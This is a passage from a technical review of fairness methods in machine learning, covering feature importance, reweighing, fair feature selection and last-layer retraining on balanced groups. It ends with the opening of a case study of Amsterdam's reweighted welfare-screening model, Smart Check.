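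One of the best methods deletes words to see what happens, and others use the overall size of the gradient. In a test on 4,000 predictions about race, the half with the highest importance scores changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

This agreement arises partly because deleting a word and replacing it are similar experiments. In a linear classifier with a sex column, they are equivalent. Changing a person's recorded sex changes the score by exactly the coefficient of that column, so if the coefficient is zero, two people who differ only in recorded sex get the same decision. A zero coefficient does not guarantee the same decision for men and women who also differ in marital status, as they do in the Adult dataset.

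Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the importance of group words, an idea from Dimanov and colleagues. This consistently reduced differences between groups in false negative rates and narrowed several other gaps, mostly with little loss of accuracy. They attribute the better result to how they set the strength of the penalty. Dimanov and colleagues had tuned for accuracy, while Wang and colleagues tried several strengths and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and measured fairness on separate data.

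Importance scores failed at a third task, picking the fairest of several models. The candidates included versions of the language model BERT trained on data with balanced groups, or with balanced combinations of group and label. Measuring the effect of swapping group words on a validation set was more reliable than any importance score, but neither approach ranked the models better than chance on gaps in accuracy and error rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that fairness corrections change how importance spreads over the words, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. A researcher who judges fairness from a coefficient before and after reweighing is also comparing different models.

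The findings of 2020 and 2025 are therefore compatible. Within one model, an importance score can flag predictions that depend directly on a mention of the group. A penalty on importance can help if someone also measures the disparity and tunes the penalty to reduce it. Neither use assumes that a low score means equal treatment, and that inference fails when the model can use proxies or someone has trained it to look fair.

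Explanations can also identify the proxies that remain after the protected attribute is removed. In the undergraduate thesis *FairLay-ML*, Yu (2023) examined 24 unfair models, including logistic regressions and support vector machines. The explanations were very clear for only four of them, and acting on these made three models fairer without reducing accuracy. In one case, the model used native country as a stand-in for race, and masking that column helped.

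### Fair outcomes and fair explanations

A recent survey treats the two questions as separate kinds of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call an explanation method fair if

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

E(X) is the explanation a person receives, A is the protected attribute, and X_rel contains the features relevant to the task, excluding the protected attribute and its proxies. Among people with the same relevant features, explanations should have the same distribution in every group. The survey gives the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but debt counts more against one and income counts more in favour of the other.

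Popoola and Sheppard describe the two kinds of fairness as partially independent, and the blood pressure model shows how they can conflict. When the model includes age, the older and younger groups have equal average scores, but two people with the same blood pressure get different explanations because their ages differ. Removing age makes their explanations match but makes the older group's scores too high. The definition also leaves the analyst to make the difficult decision of whether marital status is relevant to income or a proxy for sex. A model that ignores sex can pass the test and still have a gap if marital status counts as relevant, but the same model fails if it counts as a proxy.

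The survey also argues that no method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify fair explanations. Somebody could build a model that behaves fairly on the cases an auditor is likely to try and unfairly on others. This objection barely applies to a linear classifier with published coefficients, because the auditor can see how it treats every possible case. But to calculate the gap between men and women, the auditor also needs data on how the two groups differ in each feature.

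## Choosing features by their effect on fairness

A penalty on one feature doesn't stop the model from using proxies for that feature. With feature selection, the analyst decides which features the model may use. If altering the training data showed more accurately which features are fair, it should also lead to a fairer selection. But researchers use "fair selection" to mean different things: leaving out features that people consider unfair to use, leaving out proxies for the protected attribute, or choosing the features that give the model with the smallest gap between groups.

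### What counts as a fair selection

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) asked 200 American crowd workers about features in the COMPAS data. They define a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all its features fair to use, so adding a feature can lower the score but not raise it. In one variant, people judge whether a feature is fair to use if it makes predictions more accurate, and in another, whether it is fair to use if it makes one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

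The workers rated the current charge and the number of earlier offences as fairest, followed by the juvenile record. Age, sex and race came last. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2025 paper, objects that such judgments may bring in people's own prejudices.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine features. Models with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants. The researchers explain that the features people accepted carried little information about race, and warn that this may not hold for other data. Part of the pattern follows from the definitions, because a model with no features has perfect process fairness and makes the same prediction for everyone. Models with high process fairness were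 also less accurate, since people objected to age, which predicts reoffending well.

Identifying proxies by their correlation with a protected attribute requires a cut-off. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) counts a feature in real data as fair if this correlation is below 0.10. Features that each fall below the cut-off can still exceed it when combined. For example, if ten features each have a correlation of 0.09 with sex and are uncorrelated with each other within each sex, the weighted sum that best predicts sex has a correlation of 0.27 with it.

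*Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) searches directly for the feature subset with the smallest gap. For a logistic regression on German Credit, the search reduced the features from 20 to 6 and the demographic parity difference from 0.080 to zero, while accuracy fell from 75 to 70 per cent. But 70 per cent of the borrowers in this dataset are good, so a model that accepted everyone would have an accuracy of 70 per cent, a gap of zero and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) of 0.82. These are the published figures, so the six features were probably too weak for the model to reject anybody. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, include accuracy in the objective by maximising AUC minus a penalty for unfairness, and the analyst sets the size of the penalty.

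### Selecting features on reweighed data

The simplest selection method for a linear classifier scores each feature by its association with the label and keeps the best ones. Recursive elimination trains the model, deletes the feature with the smallest standardised coefficient, and repeats until the desired number remains. An L1 penalty selects features during training by adding λ × Σ|β_j| to the loss. In a logistic regression, the coefficient on feature j is then zero if

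|Σ w_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij| ≤ λ

with the predictions p_i taken from the model without that feature. The left-hand side measures how strongly the training examples pull the coefficient away from zero. It contains the example weights w_i, so reweighing can change which features survive.

For example, in the invented city with two districts, district is a proxy for ethnic group, and the analyst has left out the group column. If the lung condition depends only on group, the pull on the district coefficient is 45 in the original data and 0 after reweighing. Any L1 penalty would then drop district from the reweighed data, correctly, since district is only a proxy. If polluted air in the north causes the condition, the pull falls from 75 to 50. A penalty of 60 would then keep district in the original data but drop it after reweighing, although district is the true cause.

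Selecting features on reweighed data can remove the protected attribute when it is among the candidates. Reweighing makes group and label independent, so any method that scores features one at a time gives the group column a score of zero and drops it. But that column's coefficient brings the groups' predictions together after reweighing. When pollution was the cause, reweighing cut the gap in average predicted risk from 18 to 1.1 points with the group column, but only to 11.9 without it. Selecting features on the reweighed data therefore loses almost two thirds of the reduction. The selection makes no difference if the final model trains on the original data. Recursive elimination down to one feature would also delete the group column, because its reweighed coefficient is smaller than the one on district.

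No published study seems to have selected features on reweighted or resampled data, retrained the model and compared its group gap with that of a model whose features were selected on the original data. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came close to this comparison with a second dataset, on police stops in New York, used to predict whether a person carried an illegal weapon. Because 97 per cent of the cases had the same label, they discarded cases until the two classes were equal in size. They then used an L1 penalty to select 16 of the 30 features, retrained models on subsets of these and measured the gaps, but did not select features on the unbalanced data for comparison. *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making* (Langenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of reweighing and of the number of features in logistic regressions, but separately.

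### Scoring features by the gap

A more direct approach is to remove a feature, retrain the model and see what happens to the gap. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define two scores for feature j:

ρ_perm(j) = h(y, f_π(j)(X_π(j)), z) − h(y, f(X), z)

ρ_occl(j) = h(y, f_−j(X_−j), z) − h(y, f(X), z)

Here h is a measure of the gap, such as the demographic parity difference, y contains the labels and z the groups. The original model f is trained on the data X. For the permutation score, the analyst shuffles column j and trains a new model. For the occlusion score, the analyst removes the column instead. A negative score means that the gap shrinks when the feature is shuffled or removed, so the feature harms fairness. Unlike the fairness Shapley values of Begley and colleagues, which divide one trained model's gap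 among its features, these scores account for how other features take that feature's place after retraining.

Little and colleagues first simulated 1,000 people with ten features. Five features affected the label equally, and two of those five had higher averages in the protected group. As expected, with a random forest, all five had positive accuracy scores, and the two that differed between groups had strongly negative fairness scores.

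The study included no linear classifiers, but its simulation is simple enough to work out how one would behave. The best linear model with all ten features would have a gap of about 15 points in positive predictions between groups. Removing one of the two group-related features would reduce the gap to about 9 points, and removing both would eliminate it. Each feature's score would therefore capture only about 6 points, and the two scores together would account for about 12 of the 15. Little and colleagues acknowledge that the permutation score may miss part of a feature's effect when other features carry the same information.

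Retraining once per feature is slow when there are many features. For Adult and German Credit, the researchers instead trained 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features. For each feature, they compared the average gap of the forests trained without it to the average gap of all the forests.

On Adult, "husband" had the most negative fairness score of the 96 yes-or-no and numeric columns. Capital gains were among the best predictors, while weekly working hours helped accuracy but hurt fairness. On German Credit, the loan's duration and amount were predictive and fair, but the protected attribute was the invalid sex column.

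The result confirms that "husband" is a strong proxy, but deleting it from a full model might improve fairness less than its score suggests. Each small forest saw only about 19 columns, so "husband" usually appeared without "wife" or "married". In a model with all the columns, these could take its place, just as marital status took the place of sex in Begley and colleagues' network when the network stopped relying on sex.

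### A useful feature and a harmful one

A feature's effect on accuracy can be almost the opposite of its effect on fairness. Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and knows each applicant's payment record and whether they have a company car. In each sex, 40 per cent have a good payment record, 20 per cent a mixed one and 40 per cent a poor one. Whatever their record, 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have a company car. Loans are repaid by 90 per cent of applicants with a good record and 10 per cent of those with a poor one. Among applicants with a mixed record, 52 per cent of those with a company car repay, compared with 46 per cent of those without one.

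A logistic regression approves everyone with a good record, rejects everyone with a poor one and uses the car to decide about the rest.

| Features in the model | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record and car | 82.6% | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Payment record only | 82.2% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Car only | 50.6% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Removing the payment record lowers accuracy by 32 points and widens the gap by 48. The car adds 0.4 points of accuracy but causes the whole gap, so its occlusion score is −12 points. An analyst who ranked features by accuracy alone might overlook the car.

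Reweighing would not reveal the problem either. Men and women repay almost equally often (50.2 and 49.4 per cent), so Kamiran and Calders's weights all lie between 0.99 and 1.01. The reweighed model makes the same decisions, so the gap stays at 12 points. An L1 penalty strong enough to drop the car would close the gap, but it would drop the car only because the car is a weak predictor.

### Whether the choice carries over to similar data

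A selection of features that narrows the gap on one dataset may widen it on another. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated versions of Adult. An algorithm inferred which features were causally linked, but could not always determine which was the cause. For example, sex might affect occupation, or occupation might affect how people perceive sex. The researchers generated one dataset for each interpretation and trained logistic regressions with different features left out.

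Monjezi and colleagues found that, on one dataset, dropping working hours and marital status raised the gap in true positive rates by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age lowered it by up to 0.13. On the other dataset, every deletion they tried lowered the gap. Earlier studies they cite had found that using fewer features often makes models less fair, and the results on the first dataset mostly fit that finding.

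The two interpretations should be able to describe the original data equally well, so some of the difference may come from the simple models that generated the datasets. The difference is still a good reason to measure the gap again whenever the data change, including after reweighting or oversampling.

### Features that matter in one subgroup

All these methods give each feature one score for the whole population. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, look for subgroups in which a feature matters much more or much less than it does overall. In their motivating example, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, bright students in a minority group study mathematics, while bright students in the majority study finance. Selecting finance students finds most of the bright ones but misses those in the minority.

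The feature importance disparity is the absolute difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and in the whole dataset. Chang and colleagues define subgroups by combinations of protected attributes and allow partial membership, so that a biracial person can count half towards each of two groups. There are too many combinations to check each one. For importance scores that add up over people, such as Shapley values, their algorithm searches for the subgroup with the largest disparity while penalising subgroups that are too small or too large.

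Linear coefficients do not add up over people, so they need another method. If G is a diagonal matrix of people's degrees of membership in subgroup g, weighted least squares gives the subgroup's coefficients:

β(g) = (XᵀGX)⁻¹ XᵀGy

The disparity for feature j is |β_j(g) − β_j|, where β_j is the coefficient in the whole dataset. The disparity changes smoothly with the degrees of membership, so a standard optimiser can increase it by adjusting them step by step. The result is a local maximum, so other degrees of membership may give a larger disparity.

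Dwork's example shows why this matters for feature selection. Suppose half of the students in each group study finance. In the majority, 60 per cent of finance students and 20 per cent of the others are bright, and in the minority the figures are reversed. The coefficient on finance is 0.4 in the majority and −0.4 in the minority. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of students, the overall coefficient is 0.32 and the minority's disparity is 0.72. If an analyst instead gives both groups equal total weight, the coefficient drops to zero, and a selection method would discard finance even though it is highly informative in both groups. The model needs an interaction term or a separate set of coefficients for each group.

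Chang and colleagues found large disparities in all four of their datasets, but some of the linear results look fragile. In data on school students, the coefficient on one feature describing the father's work was 21.7 overall and −4.0 in a subgroup of 3 per cent of the students. The dataset is small, so the −4.0 depends on very few students.

A case study on the COMPAS data used a random forest. The number of earlier offences was much more important in a subgroup consisting mainly of Native American and Black men, about 9 per cent of the training data. Training a separate model for this subgroup reduced its false positive rate by 7.5 per cent and raised accuracy by 7 per cent. Dropping the feature for everyone narrowed the disparity moderately but made the predictions noticeably worse, so in this case the feature was worth keeping despite its very unequal importance.

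Subgroups with large disparities also tended to differ from the population in their rates of positive predictions and errors. Chang and colleagues caution that a disparity is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias, because it may reflect correlations between the feature and the attributes that define the subgroup.

### Missing people, biased labels and proxies

Whether to change the data or the features depends on what is wrong with the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced bias into training sets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They never used the protected attribute as an input. To measure the strength of its proxies, they calculated the AUC for predicting it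 from the other features.

The table shows the gap in true positive rates for logistic regression.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy AUC | Undamaged data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
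| German Credit, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Under-representation had surprisingly little effect. Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap in any of these datasets, and removing the whole group widened it significantly only for women in Adult. If features predict the label in much the same way in both groups, the model can learn the relationship from either, so duplicating members of a small group is unlikely to help.

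Biased labels did far more damage, especially where proxies were strong. Without a sex column, a classifier can only learn that women have fewer positive labels through features that act as proxies for sex. When those proxies are strong, it lowers women's scores but not men's. In the Adult dataset, changing all of women's positive labels to negative reduced their true positive rate from 53 to 5 per cent, while men's stayed at about 60 per cent.

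When the proxies are weak, the model gets worse for every group. In COMPAS, where a positive prediction means no reoffending, the true positive rate fell from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants, so the gap barely changed. The support vector classifier had a gap of zero because it no longer gave anyone a positive prediction.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. The evidence is weak, because most of the differences are no larger than their standard deviations. Only the difference for unmarried people in the Adult dataset is clearly larger.

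These results help explain when rebalancing works. Duplicating women's records at random also duplicates their wrong labels. Reweighing can offset part of the error, as with under-recorded postpartum depression, but Ceccon and colleagues did not test it. Balancing the labels without regard to group does not address the problem. When Tourt, Rebman and colleagues tried six resampling methods with a logistic regression that predicts strokes, resampling improved detection but introduced significant disparities between men and women.

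The effect of removing proxies also depends on the data. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, unfairness fell sharply for unmarried people in Adult but hardly changed in the employment data, where the proxies were weak.

Because biased test labels can hide a gap, Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible target labels. They also advise using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups to test models rather than to train them.

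## Retraining the last layer of an image model on balanced groups

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied neural networks that classify images and texts. They found that refitting only the last layer on a small balanced dataset can correct a large network. Unlike Ceccon and colleagues, they recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data for training.

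### A linear classifier inside the network

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a photo into 2,048 numbers called features. The network learns these features during training, and many have no simple meaning, but one might respond to water and another to long hair. The last layer is a linear classifier on these features, so retraining only that layer is ordinary logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, although it changes coefficients and not example weights. It has four steps:

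1. Train the whole network on all the training data, without balancing anything.
2. Take a smaller set of images that the network has not seen, and randomly discard some until every combination of label and group has as many images as the rarest one.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the learned features of these images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and average the coefficients.

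### Blond hair and gender

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photos, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. The training photos are 44 per cent non-blond women, 41 per cent non-blond men, 14 per cent blond women and 1 per cent blond men. The odds of being blond are about 13 times as high for women as for men, so a network can lower its loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

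Researchers in this field usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by label and attribute, such as blond men. On CelebA, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent. Among 10,000 photos in those proportions, the original network would misclassify about 53 of the 100 blond men and the refitted one at most 12, but total errors would rise from 470 to 870.

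The Waterbirds dataset consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training images. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent.

Making the four combinations of gender and hair colour equal in size removes the association between the two, as Kamiran and Calders's weights would, and also balances the labels. If the learned features reveal a person's gender, the earlier formula applies, and the log-odds of blond hair rise by about 1.1 for women and 3.7 for men, a difference of 2.6.

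### What happened to the features

The method can work because the network has already learned the relevant features and only their coefficients are wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the original images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on original test images but 93.7 per cent on those with grey backgrounds. A network trained only on grey-background images reached 95.5 per cent. The score for a complete image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a new last layer could reduce the background's influence while still using the bird's features.

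In one experiment on CelebA, the network was trained on data with every blond man removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 21.7 per cent, but refitting the last layer on balanced photos raised this to 89.0 per cent. The network had learned to recognise blond hair from photos of women, and those features also worked for men. The large unbalanced dataset was still necessary, because training all the layers from scratch on the small balanced set gave only 77.8 per cent.

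In another experiment, they refitted the last layer of a general image classifier on pictures with random backgrounds. Swapping the background changed 12.5 per cent of the original classifier's predictions and 7.6 per cent of the refitted classifier's.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, inspected the coefficients of the retrained layer. They used Waterbirds and a set of skin images in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch on the skin. After refitting, 65 per cent of the coefficients were zero on Waterbirds and 96 per cent on the skin images. They infer that the method identifies and removes many irrelevant features.

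The share of zeros is weak evidence for this. A model with an L1 penalty generally has no more nonzero coefficients than training examples. The balanced skin dataset had at most 240 images, so at least 88 per cent of the 2,048 coefficients had to be zero, whatever the features represented.

Maps of what individual features respond to are more informative. Some features that responded mainly to the patch had lost their coefficients, while some that responded only to the lesion had kept large ones. The refitted layer still used some features that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

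An L2 penalty also makes a last layer favour directions in which the data vary a lot, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows. If features related to gender vary five times as much as features related to hair colour, they can move the score equally far with coefficients a fifth as large, at one twenty-fifth of the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It improved robustness on several benchmarks without group labels, and could also improve deep feature reweighting.

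### Worst-group accuracy and equalized odds

The four accuracies on CelebA contain the same information as the error rates used to measure equalized odds. The accuracy for blond men is the men's true positive rate, and the accuracy for non-blond men is one minus their false positive rate. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, whereas the equalized odds difference compares the rates for men with those for women.

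If all four accuracies are at least 88.3 per cent after refitting, the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate can't exceed 11.7 points. Before refitting, the network missed 53 per cent of blond men and, given its overall error rate of 4.7 per cent, at most 30 per cent of blond women. The true positive rate gap was therefore at least 23 points, so refitting cut the equalized odds difference by at least about half. This conclusion does not extend to demographic parity, because 24 per cent of the women are blond but only 2 per cent of the men.

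Worst-group accuracy can also improve while the equalized odds difference gets worse. The accuracies that Le and colleagues report imply the following changes, with water birds and malignant lesions as the positive classes. The gaps are between water and land backgrounds for the birds, and between images with and without a patch for the lesions.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
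|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.9% → 91.3% | 23.7 → 2.5 points | 13.1 → 4.2 points |
| Skin images | 64.4% → 77.7% | 0.6 → 12.8 points | 5.7 → 18.1 points |

On the skin images, much of the gain in worst-group accuracy probably comes from balancing the labels. Only 12 per cent of the training images were malignant, and the refitted model predicts cancer more readily. No malignant image had a real patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of them. The wider gaps may be an artefact of this, because the new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

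An analyst who wants equalized odds can include it in the training objective. In one test in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), plain retraining of the last layer left an equalized odds difference of 0.41. Reweighting the data reduced the difference to 0.11, and the paper's method, which adds a fairness constraint, reduced it to 0.06. AUC fell from 0.94 with plain retraining to 0.93 with reweighting and 0.92 with the constraint.

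### Balanced groups or balanced classes

Group labels are often unavailable, so researchers have asked whether balancing the classes is enough. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that retraining the last layer can help without group labels, and that class balancing alone sometimes produces a significant gain. On CelebA, balancing the classes would raise everyone's predicted log-odds of blond hair by about 1.7. This moves some blond men over the threshold but doesn't remove the link between gender and the prediction.

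In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why refitting works. Margins predicted accuracy poorly, which was evidence against their first hypothesis, that refitting finds a boundary with a wider margin. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the data used to train the whole network and in the data used to refit the last layer. Refitting brought a significant gain only when the data for the last layer was better balanced than the data for the whole network.

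The worst-group accuracy of refitted models also correlated closely with that of whole networks trained at the same ratios. The average correlation was above 0.9 on both Waterbirds and a dataset of online comments. On CelebA, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93, and each came from only five ratios, so the evidence is weaker there. Hill and colleagues conclude that class balancing and similar methods work mainly because they also make the groups more balanced.

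One such method is automatic feature reweighting, from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). It refits the last layer with more weight on the examples that the network predicts badly. On CelebA these would include many of the blond men, so the method can give them more weight without gender labels.

How the analyst balances the data can matter more than what they balance. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several versions on CelebA:

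| Balanced by | Images for the last layer | How | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | already used in training | drawing rare examples more often | 52.9% |
| Group and class | already used in training | drawing rare examples more often | 56.1% |
| Group and class | new | drawing rare examples more often | 67.7% |
| Group and class | already used in training | discarding common examples | 80.7% |
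| Group and class | new | discarding common examples | 88.3% |

The first three versions also used a different training procedure, without the L1 penalty. But discarding examples still gave 86.0 per cent without the penalty, so the penalty explains little of the difference. The difference may arise because the last layer memorises the few blond men when they are drawn repeatedly. As with the weighted support vector machine, extra weight has little effect on examples that the classifier already fits well.

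The newest results suggest that the groups need not be exactly equal. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a linear classifier with one relevant and one spurious feature, equally easy to read. Balanced training data gave an average accuracy of 92.1 per cent over the four combinations of the two features. A tenth of the mixtures they tried, many of them unbalanced, reached at least 91.8 per cent.

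That average can hide a gap in accuracy between groups. In their formula, a spurious coefficient one tenth the size of the relevant one gives an average accuracy of 91.8 per cent, but accuracy is 93.9 per cent when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 89.7 per cent when it does not. Still, when Pan and colleagues took four methods of retraining the last layer and replaced the usual data with an unbalanced mixture, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved.

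### When refitting the last layer fails

Refitting cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own colour. When 95 per cent of the digits had their class's colour, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8 to 91.6 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent of a network trained without the correlation between colour and class. When every digit had its class's colour, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to only 77.3 per cent. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a small network that a simple spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

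A feature may also mix relevant and spurious information. If one feature responds to long blond hair, keeping it disadvantages blond men with short hair, while dropping it loses information about hair colour. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured this mixing in images with a digit in one half and the object to be classified in the other. They swapped each half in turn and recorded how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9 per cent of the effect in the original network and 81.6 per cent after the last layer was refitted, compared with 95.6 per cent in a network trained without the correlation between digit and object. They attribute the mixing to a step that averages each feature over the whole image, which combines responses to the digit and the object. Replacing that step with a learned weighting of image locations raised the object's share to 95.2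 per cent.

Too few examples are another problem. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the example weight that equalises the error rates of a rare and a common class. Their model has bell-shaped classes, a squared loss and no penalty. If π is the rare class's share and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight on each rare example must be

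(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual balancing weight. When the rare class is 20 per cent of the data and there are five examples per feature, that weight is 4, but the correct one is 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalise the errors, so the rare class needs more than half as many examples as there are features, or more than 1,024 for ResNet-50. Fewer can be enough for real networks, because learned features overlap and an L1 penalty drops many of them. On Waterbirds, about 500 balanced images were enough.

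In this model, using the correct weight is also better than discarding common examples, whereas ordinary rebalancing was not better than discarding on CelebA. If each class centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, the error rate in the example above is 5.5 per cent with the correct weight and 9.1 per cent with discarding.

Wrong group labels do the most damage in the rarest group. Suppose 5 per cent of the gender labels in CelebA were wrong. Because there are 14 blond women for every blond man, 42 per cent of the people recorded as blond men would actually be women. Balancing by the recorded labels would lower the ratio of women's odds of being blond to men's from 13 to about 2.4, rather than to 1, so using gender could still reduce the last layer's loss.

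## Amsterdam's reweighted model for welfare applications

In 2023 Amsterdam tried out a reweighted model, Smart Check, on people applying for welfare. It picked out applications that seemed worth investigating. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or make a home visit. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

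Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project. They tell its history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and explain their tests in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### Fifteen features, none of them nationality

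Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a close relative of the linear classifier. It also adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution comes from a curve instead of a coefficient:

score = intercept + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Training builds each curve from many small decision trees that use one feature at a time, though the method also allows terms for pairs of features. A curve can bend, so a third registered address might raise the score much more than a second one, while a coefficient would add the same amount for each. Analysts can still plot every curve and see how much each feature contributed to one person's score. Smart Check converted the sum of these contributions into a risk score between 0 and 1 and flagged applications above 0.56.

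The reporters name four of the 15 inputs, which are earlier applications for benefits, earlier benefits received, total assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, lists only broad categories, which also include income and housing situation. The city left out gender and nationality, and avoided postal codes because they can reveal ethnic origin. It dropped age and some other variables after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The designers knew that the remaining features could still act as proxies. For example, housing and address history may well differ between people who grew up in Amsterdam and recent migrants.

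The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which covers serious mistakes in an application as well as fraud. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively, so the model could pick up any bias against migrants. More than half of the training cases had the positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

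### The first version's errors

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

Officials chose to compare groups by their false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in that group. They reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. The next table compares this measure with others for the first version of the model. The last two rows follow from figures Lighthouse Reports published.

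| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Correctly flagged, among those who needed investigation (true positive rate) | 44% | 59% |
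| Needed investigation (base rate) | 47% | 60% |

The false positive share was about 30 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. It was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one, and 14 per cent higher for men than for women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often investigated women and Dutch nationals without cause.

The nationality gap looked fairly small on the city's measure, at 4 percentage points. The false positive rate differed by 18 points, because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed an investigation, which left fewer who could be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate.

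### Reweighting by Western and non-Western nationality

The city then changed the weights of the training examples. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Kamiran and Calders's method would shift the weights in the same directions whenever the non-Western group has the higher base rate, but the published accounts do not give the city's weights.

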